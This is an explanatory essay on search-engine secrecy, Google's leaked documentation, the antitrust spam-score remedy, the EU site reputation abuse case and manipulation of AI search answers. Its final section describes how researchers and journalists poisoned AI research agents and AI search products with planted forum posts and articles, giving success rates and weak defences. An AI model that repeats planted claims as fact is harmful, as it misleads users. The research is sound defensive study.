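Google has to publish its rule against buying links to raise a site's rank, because honest owners can't follow a rule they have never seen. It doesn't publish how many suspicious links a site can have before Google acts. It also doesn't publish evidence that the rule works, such as the share of link buyers it catches and the number of honest sites it penalises by mistake.

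The case for secrecy is strongest for thresholds. Suppose Google demotes any site with more than a certain number of suspicious links, and a spammer knows only that the limit is somewhere below 1,000. The spammer can give a test site 500 such links, see whether Google demotes it, then try 250 or 750 on a new site, halving the range each time. Finding the limit to the nearest 10 takes

$$\log_2 \frac{1{,}000}{10} \approx 6.6$$

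or seven tests. If each test takes a month, the spammer needs seven months, and Google may have moved the limit by then.

A spammer with money can go faster by setting up 99 throwaway sites at once, the first with 10 links, the second with 20, and so on up to 990. This takes only a month, but rankings also move for other reasons, so the spammer may need several sites at each level. Secrecy makes the attack slower and more expensive, but a determined spammer can still find the limit. An honest owner with a single site can't experiment like this.

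### Clicks in public and in private

Google's reasons for secrecy go beyond spam. *Ranking for Research*, an internal presentation for researchers working on search, opens by advising them to be careful. It describes attempts to manipulate results as constant and well funded, and reminds staff that lawsuits can expose their emails and that leaks had repeatedly led to bad press. One slide lists competitors and "patent trolls" alongside SEOs as people who would use leaked information against the company.

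Clicks were one of the sensitive topics. Google told staff to discuss their use in search only with colleagues who needed to know and who understood not to talk about it outside the company. The same slide reads, "Google has a public position. It is debatable." Google then asked staff not to make up their own.

Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* dates the presentation to November 16, 2018. According to the article, Google's public position was that it used click data for training, evaluation, controlled experiments and personalisation. That list omits the ordinary ranking of results, for which Navboost was already using past clicks. Eric Lehman confirmed in court in September 2023 that Google used clicks in ranking.

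Some of Google's public answers went further than the official position. In February 2019, three months after the presentation, Gary Illyes took questions on Reddit and called theories about click rates and time spent on a page "generally made up crap". Read charitably, he may have meant only that Google doesn't feed a page's raw click rate straight into its ranking. But a site owner who read the answer would have wrongly concluded that clicks didn't matter.

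Hiding the use of clicks in ranking did have a defensive purpose, since spammers who believe clicks don't count have no reason to fake them. But many SEOs never believed that clicks didn't count. In 2014 Rand Fishkin asked his Twitter followers to search for a phrase and click on his page, and within hours the page rose from seventh place to first. One uncontrolled test proves little, but anyone could repeat it.

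Google could have protected itself without giving a misleading answer by declining to discuss any individual signal, including those it doesn't use. If it declined only when the answer was yes, each refusal would confirm that it used the signal. But this policy would also deprive honest site owners of useful advice, such as that they needn't fill in the old keywords tag.

### Two leaks

In January 2023 somebody posted roughly 45 gigabytes of Yandex's source code on a hacking forum. Yandex denied that hackers had broken in, and said the files were old and differed from the code it was running. They included a list of 1,922 ranking factors, more than half of them marked as unused or deprecated.

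The SEO consultant Mike King also found starting weights for some of the factors. The heaviest penalty was for advertising on the page, and another factor penalised pages with many commercial links from SEO sites. Yandex used a learned model for its final ranking, so these weights alone didn't determine a page's position. They were real settings, but the leak isn't a good test of the case for secrecy because the person who posted the code said that the anti-spam rules were missing.

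Journalists also reported finding filters in the leaked code that kept pictures of Vladimir Putin out of the results for insulting queries. After its own inquiry, Yandex acknowledged that staff had used manual workarounds to adjust image and video search. The company had long presented its results as produced automatically by algorithms, a claim outsiders couldn't have checked without the code.

In March 2024 Google accidentally published internal documentation on the code-sharing site GitHub. The documentation was for its Content Warehouse API, a programming interface to the data it stores about web pages. Fishkin and King publicised the documents in May. Google confirmed that they were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information". The documentation describes about 14,000 attributes, or fields in which Google can store a fact about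 a page or site. It doesn't show which attributes affect ranking, or by how much.

Several attributes sat awkwardly beside what Google's representatives had told site owners over the years.

| Topic | Public statements | Leaked documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | theories about click rates are made up | counts of good clicks, bad clicks and longest clicks |
| Authority | Google has no overall authority score for a site | a field named "siteAuthority" |
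| New sites | no "sandbox" holds them back | a field for a site's age, used to "sandbox fresh spam" |
| Chrome | browsing data doesn't affect ranking | counts of page views in Chrome |

Some rows are not outright contradictions. Holding back new spam is different from holding back every new site, and staff who denied using "domain authority" may have meant a commercial score of that name sold by Fishkin's former company. A Chrome field might exist without affecting ranking. But U.S. Department of Justice notes of the February 2025 call with HJ Kim list a popularity signal that uses Chrome data, which makes the old denials harder to defend.

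Kim played down the leak's value to anyone trying to copy Google. The documents named some components of the ranking system but didn't give the curves and thresholds, which Kim thought nobody could work out from the documents alone. A spammer who read about "siteAuthority" learned that Google had some such score, as most SEOs had long assumed, but didn't learn how to raise it.

No published measurement seems to show that spam increased after either leak, but this is only weak evidence that the leaks did no harm. Google overhauled its ranking and spam policies in the same month that its documentation went online, and machine-written text was spreading at the time, so the leak's effect would be hard to isolate. Google had also stopped publishing the yearly totals that might have shown a change. Neither leak exposed a working spam detector with its settings, so the most dangerous kind of disclosure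 remains untested.

The leaks did let outsiders check what the companies had said about themselves. For that purpose the names of the signals were often enough.

### Spam scores and the antitrust remedy

The US antitrust case could eventually provide a better test, because the court has ordered Google to hand over actual spam scores. Mehta (2025) reasoned in the September 2 remedies ruling in *United States v. Google LLC* that Google's exclusive contracts had brought it far more queries and clicks than its competitors could get, and that sharing some of that data would help undo the advantage. Only approved companies, called "qualified competitors", would receive the data, and they would pay no more than it cost Google to supply.

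The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (December 2025) specifies the data Google must disclose. Capstone's *Google Search Remedy* also lists what Judge Mehta refused to make Google disclose, including its measures of quality and popularity.

| Google must share | Google can keep |
|---|---|
| Addresses of the pages in its index, with duplicates marked | The text it has copied from those pages |
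| When it first saw and last visited each page | Measures of page quality and popularity |
| Each page's spam score | Algorithms and ranking signals |
| Search and click records behind Glue and RankEmbed | The trained models and the raters' scores |

Competitors get one snapshot of the index data, but they get the search and click records at least twice so they can train their systems on fresh data.

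Google feared that rivals would use all this data to copy its ranking. Kim had said that the data, unlike the leaked documents, would probably reveal the curves and thresholds. One of Kim's examples was the box that offers help to people who search about suicide. Google worked hard to decide when to show it, and a competitor with the logs could look up which queries triggered it.

Judge Mehta removed anything that would directly disclose Google's ranking technology because he was concerned about copying. But he concluded that raw records of searches and clicks wouldn't reveal the "blueprints" of Google's system, and noted that Google had once shared comparable index data with Yahoo Japan. The U.S. Department of Justice had also argued that sharing index data carried no undue burden or risk of reverse engineering.

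Kim and Mehta could both be right. A competitor with millions of queries and the order in which Google ranked the results could train its own model to produce a similar order. It would then have copied much of what Google's system does without learning the formula.

Spammers can already see the order of results by typing in a query, but they can't see a page's spam score. Judge Mehta said he included the scores in the court-ordered disclosure because the index data would help competitors build a good index faster. He seems to have been more concerned with rivals copying Google than with spammers gaming it.

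Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, wrote in a January 2026 affidavit that "fighting spam depends on obscurity," as Search Engine Roundtable reports. Spammers often buy or hack a respectable site and replace its content with spam. If the scores leaked, she argued, spammers could pick out the sites that Google was least likely to suspect.

Leaked scores might also show how the detector works. A spammer could measure the links, wording and size of a million scored pages, then run a regression to find which features are associated with high scores. This would give the spammer an approximate copy of the detector without building any test sites, and the spammer could try new spam on the copy before publishing it.

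This depends on the scores reaching spammers, which the court tried to prevent. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta required competitors to meet security standards and requalify every year, and forbade them to sell or share the data without permission. The government had preferred to audit companies when suspicion arose, but Mehta thought the damage would probably be done by then. Microsoft and other competitors also have a reason to protect the scores, because they have to keep spam out of their own results.

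Even so, several companies are more likely to leak a file than one company is, and Google couldn't undo a leak. Individual scores would go out of date as pages changed, but a spammer's copy of the detector might remain useful until Google retrained the original. Google would presumably do that quickly if it knew about the leak.

The order could still be delayed or overturned. In January Google asked Mehta to postpone data sharing during its appeal, arguing that it could never recover its trade secrets even if it won, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). Mehta refused on May 7 but left Google free to ask again. Sharing was still months away, and the court had no "concrete point of reference" for the harm it might do, as quoted in MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026).

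Two weeks later Google asked the appeals court to reverse the whole monopoly ruling (PPC Land, *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*, 2026). The government has also appealed, because it wants to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). In the trial court they were still arguing over how to carry out the order, and Google complained that the government was demanding more than Mehta had intended (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Reid's prediction about spam scores therefore appears untested so far.

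### What outsiders can't check

Secrecy also hides mistakes. When Google demotes a site, neither the owner nor a journalist or regulator looking into the owner's complaint can tell whether Google found a real fault.

Favouritism is just as hard to rule out. In the 2018 presentation, Google advised staff to avoid remarks that might sound anticompetitive, such as asking why a product from its parent company, Alphabet, didn't rank higher. Google added on the slide, "We do not do such things." That may well be true, but outsiders can't distinguish a company that never favours its own products from one that has taught its staff not to write about it.

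Google could publish more evidence about its accuracy without revealing any thresholds. If it reported that 2% of its manual actions were mistakes, spammers would learn nothing about how to avoid a manual action. Detection rates for each type of spam would be riskier to publish. If Google disclosed that it caught 90% of cloaking but only 40% of paid links, spammers would buy more links. An overall error rate for honest sites wouldn't help spammers in this way, although a high one would embarrass Google.

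Riskier figures could go to an auditor in confidence. The US judgment creates a technical committee of outside experts, but its job is to help enforce the remedies, not to check whether Google's spam decisions are right. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* that the European Union has also ordered Google to give anonymised search data to eligible competitors, including AI chatbots that search the web.

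Search engines that license this data from January 2027 will have to pass external audits, but Google won't face one on the figures it reports about its costs and how it filters the data (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). DuckDuckGo, which objected to this, competes with Google and would benefit from cheaper and more complete data. Even so, an auditor bound to confidentiality could check Google's figures without revealing anything useful to spammers.

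## Third-party content on trusted sites: Google's policy and the European Union case

European regulators have also persuaded Google to stop applying one of its spam penalties in Europe. The penalty enforces the site reputation policy, which covers pages that an outside company places on an established site mainly because that site already ranks well. For example, a newspaper might let a coupon company run a section under the newspaper's name and share the income. Google says such deals mislead searchers, while publishers say they help pay for journalism.

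### Judging a new page by its neighbours

A page that went online five minutes ago has no links or clicks, so Google has to guess how good it is. Google generally presumes that a new page matches the overall quality of the other pages on its domain. It doesn't publish a formula, but a common way to make such a guess is a weighted average:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{k\,s + n\,p}{k + n}$$

Here $s$ is the quality of the rest of the site, $p$ is the page's quality as estimated from evidence about the page itself, and $n$ is the amount of that evidence. The constant $k$ sets how much evidence is needed to outweigh the site's record. Suppose $k$ is 20, a newspaper's pages average 4 out of 5, and an unknown new site gets a cautious 2. A casino company has a page that deserves 1.5.

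| Evidence about the page ($n$) | Estimate on the newspaper's site | Estimate on a new site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The presumption is very useful for ordinary journalism. A news report that deserves 4.5 starts at 4.0 on the newspaper's site, so people can find it on the day it matters, before Google has links and clicks to judge it by.

But the casino page also starts at 4.0. Its advantage shrinks as evidence comes in, but the casino company can then publish another page that starts at 4.0 again. Renting space on a trusted site is much quicker than building one, which takes years. *Explaining site reputation abuse* (Rijo, 2026) cites one practitioner's estimate that a placement costs from $600 to more than $2,000, depending on the host's standing.

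Marketers call this "parasite SEO". Defences like TrustRank fail against it because they assume that good sites seldom link to bad pages, whereas here the good site publishes the bad page itself. As with paid links, software cannot detect the deal from the page's code.

### How the rule grew

Google warned publishers about the practice years before it had a formal rule. In August 2019 it advised them not to let others use part of their site "without close supervision", according to Digiday. Some publishers' coupon pages lost search traffic that year, and a source at one publisher thought the company might wind down its coupon business.

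Google announced the policy in March 2024 and gave sites two months to comply. According to Rijo, the coupon sections of CNN, USA Today, Fortune and the Los Angeles Times stopped ranking on May 6. Forbes and The Wall Street Journal avoided the penalty because they had already blocked their coupon pages from search. Google enforced the policy through manual actions and promised automated enforcement later, but then held it back. Danny Sullivan, a spokesman for Google Search, said the company wanted to be exceedingly careful.

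Each manual action covered only the offending section, and a publisher could get it lifted. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lifts Site Reputation Abuse Policy Manual Actions* reports that some sites did so within about a week by deleting their coupon pages or marking them "noindex", an instruction to search engines to omit a page from their results.

The first version of the policy made a large exception for outside content that the publisher was closely involved in producing, though services that mainly supplied the same material to many sites didn't qualify. Reviewers therefore had to assess licensing deals, part-ownership and other arrangements that they couldn't see from the page. Google removed the exception on November 19, 2024. Its *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) said that no amount of involvement by the host changed the "fundamental third-party nature of the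 content". Google added that it wouldn't simply accept a site's own account of how it had produced the content.

The policy covered much more without the exception. Google counts freelancers and a site's own users as third parties, so almost every newspaper publishes third-party content. Google said that publishing such content was a violation only if the publisher was trying to exploit its site's ranking signals. Reviewers no longer had to judge how closely a publisher had supervised the work, but they still had to judge why the publisher ran it.

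Google also restricted where publishers could move a penalised section. Moving it to another folder on the same domain could count as evasion, because the section would still benefit from the domain's reputation. Moving it to a new domain with no reputation was usually fine, as long as the old site didn't redirect visitors there and marked any links to it "nofollow".

Forbes Advisor, which reviews financial products, was the best-known site to lose rank that autumn. According to Rijo, the analyst Glenn Gabe counted 1.7 million queries for which it had dropped in the results or disappeared. The site began to decline on September 25, the day Google rewrote its explanation of the policy, but Google has never confirmed a manual action against it.

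Enforcement reached continental Europe in January 2025. Almost all the coupon sections that outside companies ran for Italian publishers vanished from the results, according to an observer quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025). A week later, German news sites disappeared from the top results for Zalando discount codes. Kuck's *Google update voucher white labels penalized in Germany* names Focus, Bild and Spiegel among the publications that hosted such pages.

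### Ordinary income or rented rank

Google's *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam* gives the example of a dishonest payday lender that pays a respected site to publish its material. The material then appears to searchers and to Google's systems to come from the respected site. As with paid links, Google's principle is that nobody should be able to buy a better position in the unpaid results.

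The trade association News Media Europe replied the next day with *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025), which rewrites Google's post almost sentence by sentence. It replaces the post's payday lender with a brand that sponsors a page in a struggling local newspaper, which is "attempting to monetise its reputation" to pay for its reporting. The two sides describe much the same deal, but disagree about whether a publisher may sell the benefit of its ranking along with the space on its pages.

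Google has the better argument on that point. A newspaper can still show coupons and sponsored articles to its own readers, because the policy allows content meant for them and the newspaper can keep other content out of search with a noindex tag. It loses the income from people who had no interest in the newspaper but searched for a discount code and found its coupons because its journalists had earned the site a high ranking.

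Newspapers' coupon pages may not have left searchers worse off. The discount codes on a newspaper's page might work as often as those on a specialist site, and neither side seems to have published a comparison.

The publishers' complaints about enforcement are stronger. *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy* (Kirkwood, 2025) quotes Richard Reeves, who runs a British association of online publishers. He says one publisher dropped its coupon suppliers as soon as Google announced the policy and moved all the work in-house, but Google penalised it anyway and its coupon traffic never recovered. Reeves represents publishers and doesn't name this one, but if his account is accurate, Google penalised a section that was no longer third-party. He also complained that publishers couldn't tell whether Google was tracking how much of their work freelancers did.

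Thomas Höppner, a lawyer for the companies that complained to the European Commission, made the more serious accusation that Google had launched its own coupon services directly after penalising its rivals. That would give Google a motive, but it doesn't show that the motive shaped the policy. Google said a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied.

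Small publishers had reason to dislike both Google and the Commission. The marketer Lars Lofgren contrasted the big publishers, whose commercial deals the Commission was now protecting, with the small site owners whom Google had invited to its headquarters after its ranking changes ruined their sites. "Now I have to side with all the tech bros," Lofgren wrote, as quoted in PPC Land's *EU defends big publishers spam revenue while small sites burned*. If a big newspaper's rented section takes first place, it may well displace a small specialist site that tests what it recommends.

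### The Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened its investigation on November 13, 2025, under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law that sets special duties for the largest online platforms. Article 6(12) requires Google to give businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine, and Article 6(5) applies those conditions to ranking. The Commission said Google's policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites and content", as quoted in JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025).

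This gave publishers a legal argument that penalised site owners had lacked in the United States, where courts treated rankings as protected opinion. Under the DMA, Google could break the law by ranking sites unfairly and face fines of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20% for a repeated breach.

Google offered changes in the spring of 2026, and the Commission asked interested parties for comments. In May, Google hadn't published the full terms, and Search Engine Roundtable said in *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026) that it couldn't find the proposal itself.

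Another DMA case ended in July with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), which found that Google had ranked its own services, such as flight search and price comparison, above similar services from other companies. The decision does not concern the spam policy, but the Commission fined Google €890 million that day for the favouritism and another breach, so the company had good reason to take the threat of a further fine seriously.

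On August 28, 2026, Google announced that from August 30, manual actions under the site reputation policy would no longer affect searches in the European Economic Area (the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). The penalty still applies elsewhere. Google said it was adjusting its enforcement and remained worried that an overbroad reading of the DMA would stop it from dealing with real threats to its results. Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, instead welcomed "the repeal of this policy". Google's wording is more accurate, because the policy still exists in Europe with a milder consequence.

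### Separating a section instead of demoting it

In the EEA, Google may now treat a rented section as separate from the rest of its host's site. The presumption about new pages then no longer applies to the section, and $s$ in the formula above becomes the section's quality instead of the newspaper's.

In November 2024, before the European change, Google already had systems that could treat a section as a standalone site if it was very different from the rest of the site. Google said this was neither a demotion nor a sign of wrongdoing. The European change makes this separation the only consequence of breaking the policy, whereas previously Google could also penalise the section.

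Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, suggests that a separated section may end up in about the same place as a demoted one. That is probably true of bad sections, but not of decent ones. Using the same invented scale, with no evidence yet about a new page:

| New page in a rented section | With the host's reputation | Ranked separately | Under a manual action |
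|---|---|---|---|
| Casino page, section averages 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | far down or missing |
| Coupon page, section averages 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | far down or missing |

A decent coupon section can still compete with specialist coupon sites if Google ranks it separately from the rest of its host site, but a manual action removes it just as completely as the casino pages.

Separating the rented pages can even help the host, because they may no longer count against the rest of the site in the way that weak pages could under Panda. Google says site-wide signals may improve for one part of a divided site.

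The milder treatment is slow, because a separated section doesn't immediately lose the main site's ranking signals. Google says only that its systems learn to rank the two parts independently "over time", and until they do, the casino company keeps some of the advantage it paid for. The milder treatment also deters abuse less than a penalty would, for the same reason that ignoring bought links does. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* expressed the hope that the change wouldn't encourage more abuse.

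On the other hand, mistakes do less damage. If Google wrongly separates a publisher's own coupon section, the section still ranks on its merits.

Publishers in the EEA also have better ways to object. Google has promised to answer their reconsideration requests quickly and to explain its reasons in more detail. Eligible sites that still disagree can go to mediation, where an outsider tries to help the two sides agree.

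### Turning purpose into a checklist

The policy depends on why a publisher hosts a page, which a reviewer can't observe. Google now tells reviewers to ask instead whether the publisher contributed enough to the section, or supervised it closely enough, for it to count as fully part of the main site. The reviewers may consider these factors:

- whether the design and layout match the rest of the site
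- whether the pages have quality problems that the main site doesn't have
- whether somebody openly takes responsibility for the content
- whether the same or nearly the same content appears on other sites

No single factor is decisive, and reviewers can use other evidence. Google illustrates the test with three invented cases.

| | Newspaper's coupon section | Business site's article on CBD (cannabis) oils | News site's cooking section |
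|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | publisher, with a named partner | nobody named | named freelancer and the news site |
| Place on the site | the home page and articles link to it | no menu or section leads to it | matches the site's branding |
| Same content elsewhere | some of the codes | copied from an online marketplace | similar work, but interviews chosen for this site |
| Commercial links | disclosed | not disclosed | marked |
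| Is Google likely to act? | no | yes, outside the EEA | no |

A reviewer can check almost everything in the table by looking at the site and searching for copies. Two reviewers are much more likely to agree on whether an article names its author than on why a publisher accepted it. A publisher can also check the list before signing a contract, which Reeves's members couldn't do.

Google's treatment of coupons shows how much its policy has changed. In November 2024 it said that a publisher's involvement made no difference to whether content was third-party. Now Google is unlikely to act against coupons that a specialist company supplies and runs on separate software, if the publisher selects the offers, links to them from its articles and handles complaints. This appears to restore the exception Google had removed, although Google calls it a clarification. The new test applies worldwide,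 so the European case seems to have softened the rule in the United States too, even though the penalty remains there.

Clear criteria are also easier to game. A casino company could match the newspaper's fonts, add a link to the home page menu, name an editor and reword its text for each host, all without improving its advice. The requirement that somebody take responsibility is probably the hardest to fake, because a newspaper that puts an editor's name on a page of casino reviews risks its reputation with its readers. The three cases are also fairly easy. The CBD article fails nearly every test and the other two pass, so publishers whose content falls in between still have to guess.

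### Measuring the difference

Since August 30, the same page can rank well in Germany and be missing from results in the United States. In early November, *Google-Mails* (Dobler, 2026) reported that Google was telling previously penalised sites that the old manual actions no longer had any effect in the EEA. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much the rankings have changed since then.

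The split makes the effect unusually easy to study, because Google now treats the same page in two ways at once. Comparing Germany with the United States would confuse the policy with differences in language and local competition. Ireland and the United Kingdom are a better pair, as are Germany and Switzerland, since in each pair only the first country is in the EEA. Suppose that a penalised coupon page ranked 60th in both Ireland and the UK in mid-August, and that by October it was 12th in Ireland and 55th in the UK. The effect of the policy change would be

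$$(12 - 60) - (55 - 60) = -43$$

or a rise of 43 places. Subtracting the British change removes the effect of anything that happened in both countries, such as the spam update that Google began in September. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement for many pages and over several months, because a page might first rise when Google lifts the penalty and then fall as Google separates it from its host.

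Outsiders would need publishers to tell them which pages have a manual action. Google already knows, and could have its quality raters compare the Irish and British results for the same searches. That comparison would show whether searchers are worse off without the penalty, as Google predicted. The Commission has said it will monitor how Google applies the new policy, and it could ask Google for those figures.

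## Manipulated AI answers in search

Casino companies rent space on newspapers' sites to rank higher in Google's list of links. Google now often puts an AI answer above that list, and a language model writes it from a few web pages. Marketers try to get their clients into these answers, which is called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Since May 2026, Google's spam policies have explicitly covered attempts to manipulate these answers.

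### From a query to a written answer

A language model on its own makes a poor search engine because it lacks information published after its training and sometimes generates false information. Companies therefore "ground" the model by giving it pages to work from. In its remedies ruling against Google, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) explained that the system turns the user's question into search queries, sends them to a search engine and passes text from the resulting pages to the model. The model then writes a reply, usually with links to some of the pages.

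When someone asks an AI search tool which kettle descaler is safest, the tool might search for descaler ingredients, safety warnings and product reviews. The user doesn't see these queries and may never open the pages they return. A Microsoft witness told the court that AI products treat search results as fact, so bad results lead directly to bad answers.

AI answers give a manipulator much more influence per page than a list of results does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spam page is sixth in an ordinary list and 4% of searchers click on it and read its recommendation. If a model reads the same six pages and repeats that recommendation half the time, 50% of searchers receive it. They also receive it as the search engine's answer rather than as one unfamiliar site's opinion.

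The wording of a page can also sway the model directly. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that text influences models most when it closely matches the query. A site that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" is likely to be recommended to people who ask for exactly that, even if the claim is false. But matching a page to common searches is also an ordinary, approved SEO practice. The paper concludes that it isn't obvious where manipulation begins, and that catching it might require checking whether the page's claims are true.

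### FastSearch

To ground its Gemini models' answers in web pages, Google uses FastSearch instead of its full ranking system. FastSearch retrieves fewer pages and ranks them more quickly, but the court found that its results were of lower quality than those of ordinary Search. Google uses it in the Gemini chatbot and in Vertex AI, a cloud service through which other companies can ground their own products. Those companies get information from the results but not the ranked list, which Google withholds to protect its intellectual property.

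According to Search Engine Land, FastSearch also supplies AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's ordinary results. This is plausible because, according to the ruling, AI Overviews runs on a branch of the Gemini family. But it isn't established, because the ruling's description of FastSearch doesn't mention AI Overviews.

FastSearch is based on signals from RankEmbed, the learned model that compares the meaning of a query with the meaning of a page. The ruling doesn't list the signals that FastSearch leaves out. Full Search also uses Navboost's record of past clicks, the page quality score Q* and, as part of quality, PageRank. If FastSearch relies on RankEmbed alone, none of these affects its results directly, though they may have some indirect effect because Google trained RankEmbed on search logs and raters' scores. FastSearch also presumably chooses from an index that Google has already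 cleared of much spam.

Pandu Nayak's remarks leave it unclear how well RankEmbed handles rare queries. If it handles them poorly, manipulators would benefit, because few legitimate pages compete for those queries.

### One planted sentence

In 2024, Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, drawing on an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Roytburg (2024) compared such errors to the old Google bombs. But a Google bomb usually required links from many people, while this error required only one comment.

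*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tests what happens when somebody plants such a comment on purpose. Deep-research agents are AI systems that run many searches and write a report with sources. The Cornell Tech researchers gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, restaurants and how to cancel a broadband contract. Pages that anyone can write on, such as forum threads, made up 17–23% of what the agents retrieved. The agents kept retrieving the same few pages however the researchers worded the question.

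The researchers didn't post anything online. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or company to the text from one page. The chance that a report mentions the invention is

$$P(\text{mention}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{mention} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

| Agent | Retrieved the altered page | Mentioned the invention if retrieved | Mentioned it in all reports |
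|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The 38–51% range highlighted in the paper's summary comes from the third column. Across all reports, it was 22–37%, which is still high for a single sentence. Even when the agents read whole forum threads and the planted text made up less than 4% of what they retrieved, it got into 30–53% of the reports for which they had retrieved it.

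The agents were harder to fool on some topics than others. An invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30% of the reports that could have mentioned it, while an invented roadside assistance company appeared in at least 45%.

404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* described the findings as applying to the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. The researchers couldn't test the attack on those agents without publishing false claims on the real web, so they counted citations instead. Pages open to public contributions made up 12.1% of the sources cited by Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% of those cited by OpenAI's equivalent. The experiment also assumed that the planted text would stay online, but forum moderators might delete it. After an early version of the paper came out, moderators of medical supplement forums said that people were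 already trying this there.

Zhang and colleagues looked at three kinds of defence and found none satisfactory. Blocking all pages open to public contributions stops the attack but also removes useful advice. It lowered the reports' average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers attribute the small drop partly to the score, which hardly reflects what such pages add. Statistical filters that look for odd wording were worse than no filter, because the planted text was more fluent than the genuine comments around it. Comparing the finished reports with clean ones didn't help either, since one extra recommendation barely changes a report. The researchers calculated the cost of having a language model screen every source but didn't test how much planted text it would catch, so the study rules out only some cheap defences.

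### Tests on real products

Journalists have been more willing to run tests on the real web. A BBC reporter published an article on his own website naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and the winner of a championship that didn't exist. According to SEO Sherpa's *Google Just Closed the AI Search Loophole*, ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews were soon repeating this as fact. Probably nobody else had written about the subject, which made the answers easy to manipulate. But the BBC's investigation, *The AI at Google is being manipulated* (2026), also found biased answers about health and personal finance.

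Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ten AI search products more systematically. In April 2026 the researchers, from Fudan University, published articles on platforms that those products often cited. Some articles described a concept that the team had made up and included details that appeared nowhere else. Within seven days, eight of the ten products had cited them. The table covers each product's answers from the day of its first citation onwards.

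| AI search product | Answers citing the articles | Answers repeating the invented details |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 86% | 66% |
| Grok (xAI) | 94% | 53% |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 64% | 48% |
| ChatGPT | 35% | 10% |
| Google AI | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 37% | 0% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, Qwen | never cited | – |

Each percentage is based on only 5 to 35 answers, so small differences mean little. The gap between the two columns is more informative because it shows that Google's and Perplexity's products often linked to an article without adopting its details. A citation alone therefore doesn't show that a page influenced the answer.

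The team's articles also had much less effect on a question of opinion that people had already written a lot about. The products that cited the articles at all did so in 19% of later answers and repeated details from them in under 4%. The hot-dog test therefore makes it look easier than it is to change an answer about a well-known product.

The team's results depended heavily on where it published. It put 40 articles on its own website, and no product cited any of them within a week. A single article on an established platform did better. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had studied websites that the attackers own. The Fudan experiment suggests that AI search products are already less likely to cite unknown sites, and that a manipulator can get round this by using the reputation of a big platform,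 as casino companies do with newspapers.

The researchers also paid a GEO company $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within half an hour the company had published 13 posts, and within another hour Doubao was citing one of them and repeating its details. A single purchase doesn't show how often such services work.

### A promotion network in China

*GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a large-scale measurement of what such companies do. The researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company, then traced the accounts that published them to other accounts promoting the same clients. They found 3,755 linked accounts on three Chinese platforms. The 1,985 they analysed had published about 466,000 promotional articles, mostly for ordinary consumer products. On the video platform Bilibili, the typical account had nine followers, which suggests that the articles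 were not written for subscribers.

In October 2026 the researchers asked nine AI assistants, Chinese and American, for recommendations in categories that the network promoted. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. The share rises to 20% if we count every page that named the client, but some of those pages were genuine coverage. In a larger set of questions, the answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands 68% of the time.

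The study has no figures for the same brands without the promotion, so this apparent success for mostly little-known brands may not be due to it. Clients that had bought more articles weren't named more often. Answers named the client 59% of the time when a cited page named it and 15% of the time when none did, but a gap would also appear if good brands attracted both coverage and recommendations.

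China acted before Google did. In March 2026 a national consumer-rights programme showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a product that didn't exist, and the internet regulator then began a campaign that named this kind of marketing. The network kept publishing but changed its style. Half of its Bilibili articles had titles promising a ranking in December 2025, compared with 18% by September 2026. One bicycle brand's marketing switched within days from rankings to articles that called such rankings misleading and then gave the brand's "real" standing. The timing suggests the publishers were avoiding the regulator, but their clients may have wanted something different.

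### Google extends its spam policies

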